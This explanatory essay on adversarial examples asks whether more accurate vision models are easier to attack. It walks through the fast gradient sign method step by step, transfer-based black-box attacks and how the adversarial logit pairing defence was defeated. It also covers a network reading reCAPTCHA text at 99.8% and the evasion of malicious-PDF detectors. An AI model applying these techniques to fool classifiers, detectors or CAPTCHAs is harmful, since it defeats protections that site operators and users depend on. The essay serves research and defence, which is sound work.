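# Does better machine perception make systems easier to attack?

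## What does it mean for a better vision system to be easier to attack?

Machine perception is the branch of artificial intelligence that extracts information from images, sound and other signals. Its most common test is classification, in which a program receives a picture and returns a label, such as "stop sign" or "tabby cat". Since the early 2010s, most such programs have been neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with adjustable numbers that an automatic procedure tunes on labelled examples. As these networks improved, researchers found that an attacker can usually make one fail, sometimes by altering a picture so slightly that a person sees no change. Because the two developments coincided, one might suspect that better recognition caused the weakness.

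### A claim about attention

Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, gave a more modest explanation for when researchers became interested in these attacks. Ian Goodfellow, then a researcher at Google Brain, had coined the term "adversarial example" while helping to write one of the first papers on the subject. In his account, few researchers cared about inputs designed to fool a model while models still got most ordinary inputs wrong. Around 2013, networks began to match people on several benchmarks, including one for house numbers, and mistakes began to need explaining. Goodfellow made the same point in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, an article for the website KDnuggets, where he wrote that until recently it was surprising for an object recogniser to work at all because nearly any input could fool it.

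"Human-level" meant less than it sounds. People do badly on some of these benchmarks for mundane reasons (few can identify a dhole, an Asian wild dog that is one of the 1,000 classes in the ImageNet collection), and the test pictures tend to be tidier than phone photos. Still, the change was large enough to shift researchers' interests.

A larger drop in accuracy under attack does not show that networks became more fragile as they became more accurate. Suppose an old recogniser gets half of all ordinary pictures right, a new one gets 95%, and an attack takes both to zero. Accuracy falls by 50 points for the old system and 95 for the new one, yet both are equally useless under attack. Measuring fragility by the size of the drop will make almost every improved system look more fragile.

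Goodfellow also rejected the idea that deep networks are especially vulnerable. He and his colleagues had built adversarial examples for every type of model they tried, including nearest neighbour, a simple method that labels a picture by finding the most similar one in its training set. The most resistant model they had found was a deep network trained to withstand attack. These results are decent evidence against blaming neural networks as a class, but they don't compare weaker networks with stronger ones, which is necessary to test the claim about growing fragility.

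### The assumption that an attacker breaks

Using a benchmark score to predict performance assumes that the pictures are "independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d. *Identically distributed* means that the training and test pictures come from the same source, with the same mix of subjects, lighting and angles. *Independent* means that drawing one picture doesn't influence which comes next. Under those conditions, 95% on the test is a fair forecast of 95% in use, but an attacker has no reason to keep to them.

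One way to break the assumption is to send unusual inputs. Goodfellow, for example, looked for a setting that a vision model would not cope with, and photographed an apple inside a mesh bag. His family could tell that it was fruit, and their best guess was an apple. A leading vision model, given the unaltered photo, returned only the tag "material".

The other way is to find one input the model gets wrong and submit it repeatedly. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, considered a classifier that errs on 2% of CIFAR-10, a benchmark with 10,000 small test images in ten classes. An attacker who submits test images at random needs about 50 tries to find an error. Resubmitting that image for the remaining 9,950 turns brings the error rate over the whole run to 99.51%. A more accurate model only makes the search longer, and holding this attacker to a 5% error rate over 10,000 turns would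 require an ordinary error rate of roughly one in 10,000. Goodfellow suspects that the images in many tasks are too ambiguous for that. He suggests a model that keeps changing while in use. In the crudest version, the model stores every input and declines to answer when one is repeated.

How much this matters depends on what happens to the attacker after a failed attempt. Someone trying to fool a face recogniser at a guarded door risks arrest each time, while someone uploading pictures from anonymous accounts can keep trying.

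*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) argues that anything that raises a model's error on ordinary inputs should count as making it less secure, because it gives an attacker more mistakes to find. On that view, better recognition and better security mostly go together. Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, disagreed in a subsection of his own. He thought the number of errors mattered less than how easily an attacker can find them, how reliably they repeat and how many other models share them. If he is right, a network could make fewer mistakes than its predecessor and still be easier to attack, because its mistakes are easier to find.

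### How researchers measure an attack

An adversarial example is an input deliberately designed to make a model err. Goodfellow prefers this definition, which first appeared in OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017). Under it, the trick can be plainly visible, so the apple in the bag qualifies. A model errs when it departs from the correct answer, which people can also get wrong. An input still counts if it fails to fool the model; otherwise the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition.

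Most experiments use a narrower setup, in which the attacker starts from an ordinary picture and adds a change, the perturbation, whose size the experimenter caps. The cap, called the perturbation budget and written ε, usually limits how much any one pixel value can change. On the common scale from 0 to 255, a budget of 16/255 lets every value shift by up to 16 in either direction. Experimenters use the cap for convenience. If the change is small enough, a picture of a cat still shows a cat, so they know the right answer without paying someone to check.

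Goodfellow calls this a toy game for basic research, and Gilmer and his colleagues showed that doing well in it may give little protection against other attacks. They took the best-defended classifier of handwritten digits then available, which had withstood many attacks that stayed within a set limit on changes to the image. They ignored that limit and fooled the classifier by drawing a line across the digit at a random angle. The median number of tries before it made an error was six.

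Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that a model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right when an attacker can alter each input within a stated limit. Nobody can try every permitted alteration, so published figures for robust accuracy come from testing particular attacks, and the true value may be lower. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended result. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the specific wrong answer the attacker chose, so a failed targeted attack can still leave the model mistaken.

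How easy a system is to attack also depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its parameters, while a black-box attacker cannot see its internal details. Some papers let a black-box attacker send test queries to the model, but others, including *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018), do not. That paper applied the same defence to two networks of different design and found that the type of attack determined which was more accurate. ResNet-101 did slightly better under white-box attack, with 30.2% accuracy compared with 27.9% for InceptionV3, but InceptionV3 did better under black-box attack, with 46.7% compared with 36.0%.

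Black-box attacks work because adversarial examples transfer, meaning that one made for one model often fools another. The attacker trains a substitute model, makes adversarial examples that fool it, and sends them to the real target. Goodfellow's lecture presents an experiment in which Yanpei Liu and colleagues altered pictures to fool four networks at once, then tested them on a fifth that wasn't used in the attack. The fifth network classified between 0% and 6% of the pictures correctly, depending on which network was held out.

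### Three things "easier to attack" can mean

In the narrowest sense, a better vision system is easier to attack if the same attack, with the same budget and knowledge, causes more errors in it than in the old system. Robust accuracy measures this kind of weakness, which lies in the model's own recognition.

A system can also become easier to attack because more kinds of input can influence it. A classifier that cannot read processes a handwritten word only as a pattern of strokes, while a system that can read also processes it as information, and perhaps as an instruction. This makes a new attack possible without making any old attack more effective. Error rates under a fixed attack are a poor guide to this kind of change, because a system that cannot read the word would ignore it and get a perfect score.

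An attack may also succeed only as often as before but do more harm, because people have trusted the system with more. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a guide to attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) measure risk by the extent of the threat and the severity of the outcome. They warn that the consequences of failure grow as people use these systems in higher-stakes work, and people trust systems with such work largely because they are accurate. Goodfellow's 2019 paper gives the example of a detector of faked images that is right 99% of the time. A forger uploads candidates until one gets through. The detector's approval then makes that image more believable than if there were no detector, and this effect grows with the detector's reputation.

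### When the more fragile model is still the better one

Even in the narrowest sense, being easier to attack does not settle which model to use. Take an old model that errs on 20% of clean inputs and 60% of attacked ones, and a new model that errs on 5% of clean inputs and 90% of attacked ones. (The numbers are invented.) The new model is plainly more fragile. If a share *p* of all inputs are attacks, the overall error rates are:

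old model: 0.20 × (1 − *p*) + 0.60 × *p*

new model: 0.05 × (1 − *p*) + 0.90 × *p*

| Share of inputs that are attacks | Old model's errors | New model's errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 5% |
| 10% | 24% | 13.5% |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 50% | 40% | 47.5% |
| 100% | 60% | 90% |

The new model gains 15 points on clean inputs and loses 30 on attacked ones, so the two models break even when one third of inputs are attacked (the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss, or 15/45). Below that share, the new model makes fewer mistakes overall. Very few systems face an attack on every third input, so on these figures most users are better off with the new model despite its weakness.

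The calculation treats every mistake as equally harmful, which is often wrong. If an error under attack does ten times the damage of an ordinary one, the break-even share falls from 33% to a little under 5%. The calculation also treats *p* as fixed, but a model with a known weakness may well attract more attacks. Goodfellow made both simplifications in his own version and acknowledged them.

An attacker who finds one successful input and keeps repeating it shifts the calculation the other way, in the new model's favor. Both models then fail on every attacked input, so their failure rates under attack rise from 60% and 90% to 100%. The old model's greater robustness no longer helps, and the new model makes fewer errors overall at any share of attacks below 100%, because it still does better on everyone else's pictures.

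### Adversarial logit pairing and the 7.1% threshold

In his lecture, Goodfellow did this calculation with real models, and his example of a defended model came from his paper with Kannan and Kurakin. Their method, adversarial logit pairing (ALP), builds on adversarial training, in which a network learns to label attacked versions of its training images correctly. ALP also penalises the network for any difference between its logits (the raw scores it produces for each class) for a clean picture and for the attacked copy. If the picture shows a cat, the network therefore has to give the copy the same scores as the original, as well as label it "cat". They hoped that this would push the network towards features like the position of the ears and away from whatever the attack exploits.

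They reported 27.9% accuracy for the ALP network and 0.7% for an undefended one on ImageNet, under white-box targeted attacks with a budget of 16/255. ALP's clean accuracy was slightly lower, at 72%. When Goodfellow plotted overall accuracy against the share of attacked inputs, ALP overtook the undefended network at about 7.1%. If the plot uses the same figures, this crossing point implies that the defence lowered clean accuracy by about two points. A third network, adversarially trained on a mixture of clean and attacked pictures without the pairing penalty, had better clean accuracy than ALP and better robust accuracy than the undefended network, but it was not the best of the three at any share of attacks.

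Goodfellow warned that accuracy under attack is usually an upper bound, measured with one particular attack, and that a better attack could move the threshold. The attacks behind the 27.9% took at most ten steps. Each step computes the small change to the picture that would push the network furthest towards the wrong answer, then applies it while keeping the total change within the allowed limit.

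The smarter attack came in July 2018, the month after Goodfellow wrote up the lecture, and it was simple. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, took the ALP network and test code that Kannan and colleagues had released, and found that raising the number of steps from 20 to 100 already cut the network's accuracy sharply. With up to 1,000 steps, the network got 0.6% of attacked pictures right, and 98.6% of the attacks produced the specific wrong label the attacker wanted. Plots of the network's error around individual pictures suggested why. ALP had sometimes made the error surface bumpier, which slowed an attack that climbs it step by step but didn't remove the wrong answers at the top. OpenAI's article had described this kind of failure a year earlier as gradient masking, in which a defence hides the clues that lead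 to a model's weak points without removing the weak points themselves.

Kannan and colleagues told Engstrom's team that the published 27.9% came from different networks, which they had not released, so the 0.6% refutes the robustness of the released model but only casts doubt on the original number. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested more widely, and their results were somewhat more favorable to ALP. One released ALP model, tested on Tiny ImageNet, a cut-down version of the benchmark, did fall from 31.8% to 3.6% when they used more steps and restarted the attack from 100 different points. But when they trained their own networks, adding ALP to adversarial training sometimes helped. With training on half clean and half attacked pictures, it raised robust accuracy from 9.4% to 13.5% and lowered clean accuracy by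 1.1 points. With attacked pictures only, it raised robust accuracy from 16.3% to 16.5%, a difference of two pictures in a test of 1,000, and lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points. They could not tell whether even the larger gain was real or another effect of the bumpy surface.

By the break-even calculation, the half-and-half version is more accurate overall than the same training without ALP once about 21% of inputs are attacks, while the other version needs more than 95%. Engstrom and colleagues found that the released ImageNet network and an undefended network both ended near 0% accuracy under attack. The gain under attack had therefore almost vanished, and without a gain, no share of attacks justifies giving up clean accuracy.

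The episode also complicates the narrowest meaning of "easier to attack", which compares both models under the same attack. Ten steps were enough to defeat the undefended network but too few to reach the top of ALP's bumpier loss surface, so the identical test made ALP look more robust than it was. A fair comparison between an older and a newer vision system has to strengthen each attack until more effort stops helping, and that may take far more steps on one system than on the other.

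## What did the first networks that read house numbers and CAPTCHAs achieve?

Around 2013, networks caught up with people on several benchmarks, including reading house numbers. Goodfellow and four colleagues at Google built the network that did this, to read the numbers on buildings photographed by Street View, the street-level imagery in Google Maps. A few months later they tried the same kind of network on CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep automated programs out, which then usually asked visitors to type a distorted word. CAPTCHA designers had distorted the words on purpose to make machines fail, whereas house numbers are hard to read by accident. The network had almost no trouble with the CAPTCHA words, though it should have struggled if better perception made networks easier to fool.

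### Reading a number in stages

In 2011 Netzer, Wang and colleagues released SVHN, a public collection of about 600,000 digits from Street View. Their paper, *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning*, also described the system Google was then using. A detector slid a window across each panorama to find anything that looked like a building number. A second program proposed vertical cuts to separate the digits, and a classifier tried to recognise whatever lay between each pair of cuts. The program searched for the combination of cuts and digits with the best total score, which also took into account whether the digits had the proportions of a typical font. A person then checked the results.

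Errors accumulate in a chain like this. If a cut goes through the middle of an 8, the classifier gets half a digit and can't recover the rest. Even with perfect cuts, the best classifier in the paper would get only about 74% of three-digit numbers right, because it got 90.6% of single digits right, assuming its errors were independent. Classifiers that used hand-designed features got 85.0% of single digits right or less.

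### One network for the whole number

In *Street Number Transcription with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues (2013) replaced the cutting, classifying and searching with a single network that turned pixels into a complete number. A separate detector still had to find the number in the panorama and crop the picture around it, so that the number usually filled at least a third of the cropped picture's width. The network then located the number more precisely within the crop and separated and recognised its digits.

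A convolutional network slides small grids of adjustable weights, called filters, across an image. In this network, each filter covered 5 by 5 positions. At each step, the filter multiplies the values under it by its weights and adds up the results, so a filter whose weights match an upright stroke produces a high value wherever one appears. Since the weights are the same everywhere, the network doesn't have to learn what a 7 looks like separately for each part of the image. The next layer runs its own filters over the first layer's output, so it can respond to combinations of strokes. Each layer also keeps only the highest value in each 2-by-2 window, which makes the result less sensitive to slight shifts in position.

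Recognition networks of the time typically had two to four convolutional layers. The best network on SVHN had eight, followed by three layers of other kinds, and took about six days to train. Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that the early layers found and separated the digits and the later layers recognised them. Their experiments support this only in part. Networks with more layers read numbers more accurately, but that doesn't show which layers did which job.

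The last layer feeds six small classifiers. One gives a probability for each possible length of the number, from zero to five digits or "more than 5". The other five each cover one position and give a probability for each of the ten digits there. To get the probability of a whole number, the network multiplies:

P(S | X) = P(L = n | X) × P(S₁ | X) × P(S₂ | X) × … × P(Sₙ | X)

Here X is the picture, S is the number, L is its length and Sᵢ is the digit in position *i*. The formula treats the digits as independent given the picture, so the network's prediction for the second digit does not affect its probabilities for the third.

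The paper illustrates this with a photo of the number 175. The most probable digits in the first three positions are 1, 7 and 5, and multiplying their probabilities by the probability of length three gives about 0.66. The most probable four-digit reading is 1751, at about 0.013. Both products contain the same three digit terms, so the fifty-fold gap comes from the lower probability of length four and the extra factor for the final 1.

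This makes the search quick, because the program can choose the best digit for each position separately and then compare one candidate of each length, instead of trying every number up to 99999. Because the probabilities are multiplied, the overall probability can be modest even when each one is high. Four factors of 0.9, for instance, give about 0.66.

The fixed set of positions limits how long a number the network can read. MIT Technology Review's *How Google Cracked House Number Identification in Street View* raised the possibility of reading telephone numbers or number plates the same way, but Goodfellow and colleagues doubted that their method would scale to long sequences.

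### How close it came to people

The best network read 96.03% of the house numbers in SVHN correctly, with no credit for partly correct ones. Its accuracy on individual digits was 97.84%, slightly above the 97.53% of the best earlier single network. It got 91% right on Google's internal collection, which was harder. That collection held tens of millions of numbers from more than twelve countries. Some of the numbers included characters other than digits, and some of the reference answers were wrong.

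Goodfellow and colleagues put the accuracy of human operators at 98%, which is higher than both whole-number results. Netzer and colleagues had also measured human accuracy at 98.0%, but they tested a few of their own group on single digits cropped out of their surroundings, which are in some ways harder to read than whole numbers. They put human accuracy on whole numbers close to 100%, partly because their collection included only numbers that two people had transcribed identically. So the network was almost as accurate as people on isolated digits and several points behind them on complete numbers.

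To reach 98% on complete numbers, Google let the network skip pictures.

### How a confidence threshold kept errors off the map

The network's confidence is the probability it assigns to its best reading. Google could set a threshold and discard every reading that fell below it. Goodfellow and colleagues call the share of pictures that remain the coverage, and they argued that coverage at 98% accuracy matters more to a map-maker than accuracy on every picture. A wrong number on a map sends someone to the wrong building, while discarding a picture often does no harm, because Street View may have photographed the same building several times and human operators can read whatever is left over.

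On SVHN the network reached 98% accuracy at a coverage of 95.64%. On the internal collection it managed 89% coverage at 98% accuracy, or 83% at 99%. The table converts these figures into counts per 1,000 pictures. (The SVHN counts are approximate, because the team stopped training at a different point for each measure.)

| Collection and target | Readings kept | Wrong readings kept | Readings discarded | Correct readings discarded |
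|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, no threshold | 1,000 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| SVHN, 98% accuracy | 956 | 19 | 44 | 23 |
| Internal, no threshold | 1,000 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Internal, 98% accuracy | 890 | 18 | 110 | 38 |
| Internal, 99% accuracy | 830 | 8 | 170 | 88 |

On the internal collection, the threshold for 98% accuracy removes about four fifths of the errors but also rejects 38 correct readings. Raising it to reach 99% removes only about ten more errors and rejects 50 more correct readings. The remaining errors are hard to remove without losing correct readings because the network gives them nearly as much confidence as it gives the correct ones.

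With this arrangement, Google transcribed close to 100 million street numbers, and its computers could process every view of a street number in France in under an hour. At the "human-level" accuracy of 98%, up to two million of those transcriptions would be wrong.

The threshold catches ordinary mistakes because blur, shadow and unusual lettering tend to divide the probability among several readings. The best reading then gets a low score, and Google discards it. The network also has a "more than 5" option to handle numbers that are too long. Neither measure accounts for someone who deliberately chooses a picture to mislead the network.

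An attacker with white-box access can adjust the pixels step by step, as in the attacks on adversarial logit pairing. To turn 175 into 176, the attacker raises the probability of a 6 in the third position until the product of the probabilities for the full reading passes the threshold. A stricter threshold requires a larger change to the picture, which might rule out some attacks when the size of the change is limited. But any false reading that passes the threshold still goes onto the map, because the system accepts readings based on confidence alone.

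Goodfellow and colleagues didn't try this on their network, although researchers were by then finding confident mistakes of this kind in networks that classify objects. The omission was reasonable for a map, because few people have much to gain from a house number that Google misreads, while blur and bad lighting were everyday problems.

### The CAPTCHA test

Unlike house numbers, CAPTCHAs exist to stop people who want to get past them. According to New Atlas' *Google Street View tech can solve CAPTCHA puzzles*, four researchers at Carnegie Mellon University coined the term in 2000. Google bought one of the main services, reCAPTCHA, in 2009. The service showed each visitor two words from old printed material that computers had failed to read. Earlier visitors had agreed on one of the words, which served as the test, and the answer to the other helped to digitise the text.

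Programs had beaten CAPTCHAs before. WGBH's *AI model fundamentally cracks CAPTCHAs, scientists say* (2017) reports that Ticketmaster sued a company about a decade earlier for getting past its puzzles to buy concert tickets in bulk. In 2013 the start-up Vicarious claimed a 90% success rate. A spammer can manage with a far lower rate, because a program that fails can request another puzzle.

*Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues, 2014), a revised and retitled version of the house-number paper, added a test on reCAPTCHA's hardest category of distorted text. The team trained a similar network on millions of these puzzles, and it correctly read 99.8% of 100,000 others.

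That is well above the network's score on house numbers, so images designed to defeat machines were easier for it to read than ordinary street photos. Part of the reason, as Gizmodo noted, is that a CAPTCHA is a small black-and-white image, with none of the variation in colour and lighting of a street photo. The puzzles also came from a single service and a single category, so they were close to identically distributed, which suits the way networks learn. The network had millions of chances to learn any regularities in the distortions.

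Google ran the service, so it also had access to large numbers of puzzles and their answers. Most attackers would have had to collect and label their own, perhaps by paying people to solve them. The network reached 99.8% with that much data, and an outsider with less might have done worse.

Goodfellow and colleagues warned against concluding that reCAPTCHA itself had failed, since it used other signals as well as the typed answer to decide whether a visitor was human. Google's announcement of 16 April 2014, *Street View and reCAPTCHA technology just got smarter*, made the same distinction. Vinay Shet, who managed reCAPTCHA and co-wrote the paper, wrote there that "relying on distorted text alone isn't enough", but denied that reading the text made reCAPTCHA "broken or ineffective", in passages that New Atlas quoted. Google had an obvious interest in saying so. As Engadget's *Google's latest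 Street View algorithm beats its bot-sniffing security system* noted at the time, Google didn't reveal what the other signals were, so outsiders couldn't check how much protection remained.

Google's later actions were more consistent with the admission than with the reassurance. In December, Shet (2014) wrote in *Are you a robot?* that distorted text on its own was "no longer a dependable test" and introduced a version of reCAPTCHA in which many visitors only had to tick a box. This version relied mainly on a risk analysis, which Google had developed the year before, of how visitors behaved before, during and after the test. Visitors whom it couldn't confidently classify still got a puzzle. In the week before the post, more than 60% of the reCAPTCHA traffic on WordPress got the version with the tick box. Google had stopped depending on machines being unable to read, though CAPTCHAs based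 on other visual tasks followed.

### Who moves last

A distorted CAPTCHA word is an adversarial example. The network read such words almost perfectly, while other networks of the same period failed on much smaller changes. Much of the difference comes from whether the distortion or the network came first.

Whoever goes second has an advantage, because they can study choices the other side has already made. A CAPTCHA's designer goes first, choosing a set of distortions and putting them on websites, and the network's builders then collect the puzzles and train on them. In the usual attack on a classifier, the builders first train the network and put it to use, and the attacker then searches for pictures that that particular network gets wrong. Engstrom and colleagues had the advantage of going second when they defeated adversarial logit pairing with a longer attack, and the builders of Google's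 network had it over reCAPTCHA.

The same reasoning lies behind a standard rule for testing defences. In *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, the security researcher Carlini argues that a defence that survives older attacks is interesting only if it also withstands future ones, including those aimed specifically at it. Carlini was writing about defences for neural networks, whereas in a CAPTCHA the distorted text is the defence and the network is the attack. reCAPTCHA's text may have stopped the text-reading programs of its day, but it failed against a network trained on that text.

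CAPTCHA designers can change the puzzles again. Dileep George, a co-founder of Vicarious, told WGBH that earlier solvers had exploited weaknesses in one kind of CAPTCHA, and that slight changes to the puzzles were enough to stop them. He was presenting a rival system at the time, so he had a reason to belittle the older ones, but his point may well apply to Google's network too. It scored 99.8% on the kind of puzzle it had trained on, and that result doesn't show how well it would initially have handled distortions that were new to it.

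Even so, a new distortion would probably have worked only for a while. Much the same design of network had learned to read house numbers from one set of examples and CAPTCHAs from another, so its builders could presumably have retrained it once they had enough of the new puzzles. CAPTCHA designers are more restricted, because people still have to be able to read the puzzles. One reader who commented under Google's 2014 announcement put his success rate on reCAPTCHA at 90%, and another couldn't read the sample puzzles at all. These are only anecdotes, but they suggest that by then more distortion would have locked out people as well as machines.

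Better perception made the network harder to fool with distorted text, but it made the websites that relied on that text easier to abuse, at least where they had no other check. Their protection depended on machines reading badly, so nobody had to find a flaw in the websites' own software.

All 100,000 test puzzles used distortions that Google had chosen before the network existed. Goodfellow and colleagues didn't give a CAPTCHA designer the finished network and ask for words that it would misread but people would read correctly. The 99.8% accuracy therefore doesn't show how well the network would have done on such words.

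## Why did networks that scored as well as people fail on slightly altered images?

In 2013, two research groups searched for images that particular classifiers would misread, which Google's engineers hadn't done with their number reader. Both groups succeeded, and both found that an attacker could sometimes find such images without a copy of the model. Researchers took longer to explain why the classifiers failed, and the two main explanations differ on how much accuracy itself contributes.

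### Two attacks from 2013

In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked classifiers that score each input and flag it if the score is too high. When the score changes smoothly with the input, an attacker can follow its slope downwards step by step until the classifier no longer flags the input. The same method, gradient descent, trains neural networks, but the attack uses it to adjust the input instead of the network's weights.

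They altered a handwritten 3 until a simple classifier took it for a 7, although it barely looked like a 7. In a more practical test, they attacked software that detects malicious PDF files by counting certain keywords. An attacker can easily add keywords to such a file but can't safely remove any. Even so, adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to get past a linear detector, which multiplies each count by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

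Small neural networks resisted the basic attack much better. Their scores hardly changed across large regions, so the attack had no slope to follow and stopped. Biggio and colleagues restarted it by adding a second term that moved each file closer to known harmless ones. The networks' apparent robustness was an early case of gradient masking, which later made adversarial logit pairing look stronger than it was.

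The attack also worked without full knowledge of the detector. The team trained a substitute on 100 files that the real detector had labelled, attacked the substitute, and got past the real detector only slightly less often than with full knowledge.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, turned to deep image classifiers, including AlexNet, one of the best on ImageNet at the time. For a picture *x* and a wrong label *l*, they looked for the smallest change *r* that would make the network answer *l*. Their program minimised

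c × |r| + loss(x + r, l)

while keeping every pixel value valid. The first term penalises a large change, and the second penalises any answer other than *l*. The constant *c* sets the balance between them, and the program searched for a value that kept the change small but still produced the wrong label.

Researchers found a small change that caused a mistake for every picture they tried, on every network they tested. AlexNet labelled a random selection of altered pictures "ostrich", after changes that averaged less than 2 on the 0 to 255 scale for pixel values. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, tailored changes of about 0.06 (with pixel values from 0 to 1) made a small network misread every picture. Random changes did far less harm. Random noise of size 1 left the digits hardly readable, yet the classifier still got 51% right.

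The adversarial examples also fooled other networks, though less often than later summaries suggest. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training pictures into two halves and trained a network of the same design on each. The second network misclassified only 5.9% of the altered digits that always fooled the first, compared with 2.4% of digits altered by random noise of the same size. When the team enlarged the changes to 0.1, the second network's error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for equally large random noise. The two networks shared no training pictures, so the weakness couldn't come only from quirks of one training set.

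Across the few models in the same experiments, accuracy was a poor guide to how much change each could take. A heavily restricted linear classifier misread 20% of ordinary test digits and needed an average change of 0.14 before it got everything wrong, while a network with two hidden layers misread only 1.5% and needed 0.065. That comparison hints that more accurate models are more fragile, but a third model, with 1.9% errors, needed 0.086, more than the 0.062 needed by another linear classifier with 7.4% errors.

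Szegedy's team suggested that adversarial examples might be like the rational numbers, so rare that a random test never lands on one, yet close to every picture. That would explain why ordinary tests miss them, but not why a second network fails on the same ones.

### The fast gradient sign method

A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the repeated search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

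x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here *x* is the picture, *y* is its correct label, and θ is the network's weights. *J* is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse.

1. Run the picture through the network and calculate the cost.
2. Work backwards through the layers to find, for each input value, whether raising it slightly would raise or lower the cost. (This is ∇ₓ*J*, the gradient.)
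3. Discard the size of each slope and keep its sign, so that each value gets +1 or −1.
4. Multiply these signs by the budget ε and add the result to the picture.
5. Cut back any value that has left the valid range, a practical step that the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) includes.

Step 3 changes almost every value by the full amount allowed, including values with very little influence on the answer. Because the limit applies to each value separately, changing one value doesn't reduce how much the others can change. If the limit applied to the total change instead, changing the less influential values would waste some of it.

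The method worked on very different models. Changing pixels by up to a quarter of their range, which people can see but easily read through, raised a simple linear classifier's error on MNIST digits to 99.9%. A deeper network, of a type that misread under 1% of ordinary digits, misread 89.4% of the altered ones, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those wrong answers. A confidence threshold like the one Google used for house numbers would have let most of these errors through. Goodfellow and colleagues also got GoogLeNet, a much larger ImageNet classifier, to change its label for a picture by shifting the picture's pixel values by about one step on the 8-bit scale of ordinary images.

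### How small changes add up

One explanation starts with a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight and sums the products. If an attacker raises every value that has a positive weight and lowers every value that has a negative weight, each change moves the score in the same direction, and the effects add up.

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. Give every weight a size of 0.001, and let each value change by 2/255. One such change moves the score by about 0.000008, which is negligible. Aligned, all of them together move it by

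0.001 × 2/255 × 150,528 ≈ 1.18

If the signs are random, most of the movements cancel, and the typical total is

0.001 × 2/255 × √150,528 ≈ 0.003

In a two-way classifier that converts its score to a probability with the standard logistic function, lowering the score by 1.18 reduces the probability of "cat" from 70% to 42%, while lowering it by 0.003 changes the probability by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

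The gap widens with the number of inputs, because the aligned total grows in proportion to that number while the random total grows only with its square root. In the table, the weights and the change per value stay the same.

| Picture | Input values | Aligned shift | Typical random shift | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit | 784 | 0.006 | 0.0002 | 28 |
| CIFAR-10 picture | 3,072 | 0.024 | 0.0004 | 55 |
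| 224 × 224 colour picture | 150,528 | 1.18 | 0.003 | 388 |

In practice, a model with more inputs tends to have smaller weights. Smaller weights shrink the shift from random noise and the shift from deliberate changes by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays the same. A system that copes well with random noise, such as the grain in a dark photo, may therefore still fail when someone chooses whether to brighten or darken each pixel. In this simple model, the more pixels a picture has, the less a system's performance on random noise tells us about how it will handle an attack.

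Goodfellow and colleagues supported the argument with a training experiment. A network trained on digits with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel still misread 86.2% of attacked digits. Training on digits altered by the fast gradient sign method reduced the error to 17.9%. The changes to each pixel were the same size in both cases, but random changes almost never line up with the weights.

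Goodfellow's team argued that deep networks, though not linear, had been designed to be nearly so. Many use rectified linear units, which leave positive values unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, because these units make networks easier to train. On this account, near-linear parts helped make deep networks trainable, and therefore accurate, but also made them fragile by letting small changes accumulate. Less accurate models can be fragile too. The plain linear classifier did even worse under attack, and such classifiers are much less accurate on ordinary digits.

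The account also offers a reason why altered images that fool one network often fool another. If the direction of a change is what matters, and two networks trained for the same task learn roughly similar weights, then a change aligned with one network's weights is partly aligned with the other's. To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues gave a linear classifier the altered digits that had fooled a deep network. When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function network, a much less linear model that responds only near points it has learned, gave the same wrong answer as the deep network in 54.3% of the cases where both were wrong. The researchers acknowledged that this left some of the shared mistakes unexplained.

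### What the linear account leaves out

If a deep network behaved like a linear function around each picture, a picture and its attacked copy would lie in the same linear region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this by dividing the path between them into stretches on which the network is exactly linear. The two usually lay on different stretches, and the network switched between linear functions more often along the attack's direction than along random ones. This refutes the strict version of the linear explanation but not a looser one, because the output can change slope many times along the path and still keep rising as small changes add up.

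Results with large budgets also cast doubt on the linear explanation. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), the single-step attack caused errors on about 63% to 69% of ImageNet pictures with budgets from 2 to 32 on the 0 to 255 scale. In a linear model, a budget 16 times larger moves the score 16 times as far, so one would expect the error rate to vary more. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, add that making classifiers less linear hasn't made them more robust.

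A larger gap is that the arithmetic shows what an attacker can do with a given set of weights, but not why training produces weights that respond to patterns people can't see, or why separately trained networks respond to the same patterns. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, blamed overfitting, in which a model learns chance features of its training pictures. They argued that the boundary between two classes can tilt until it passes very close to real pictures, and that better training should straighten it. Ilyas and colleagues proposed nearly the opposite, that the patterns people can't see do help identify the class, and that networks are right to use them, at least if accuracy is the only goal.

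### Fragile patterns that improve accuracy

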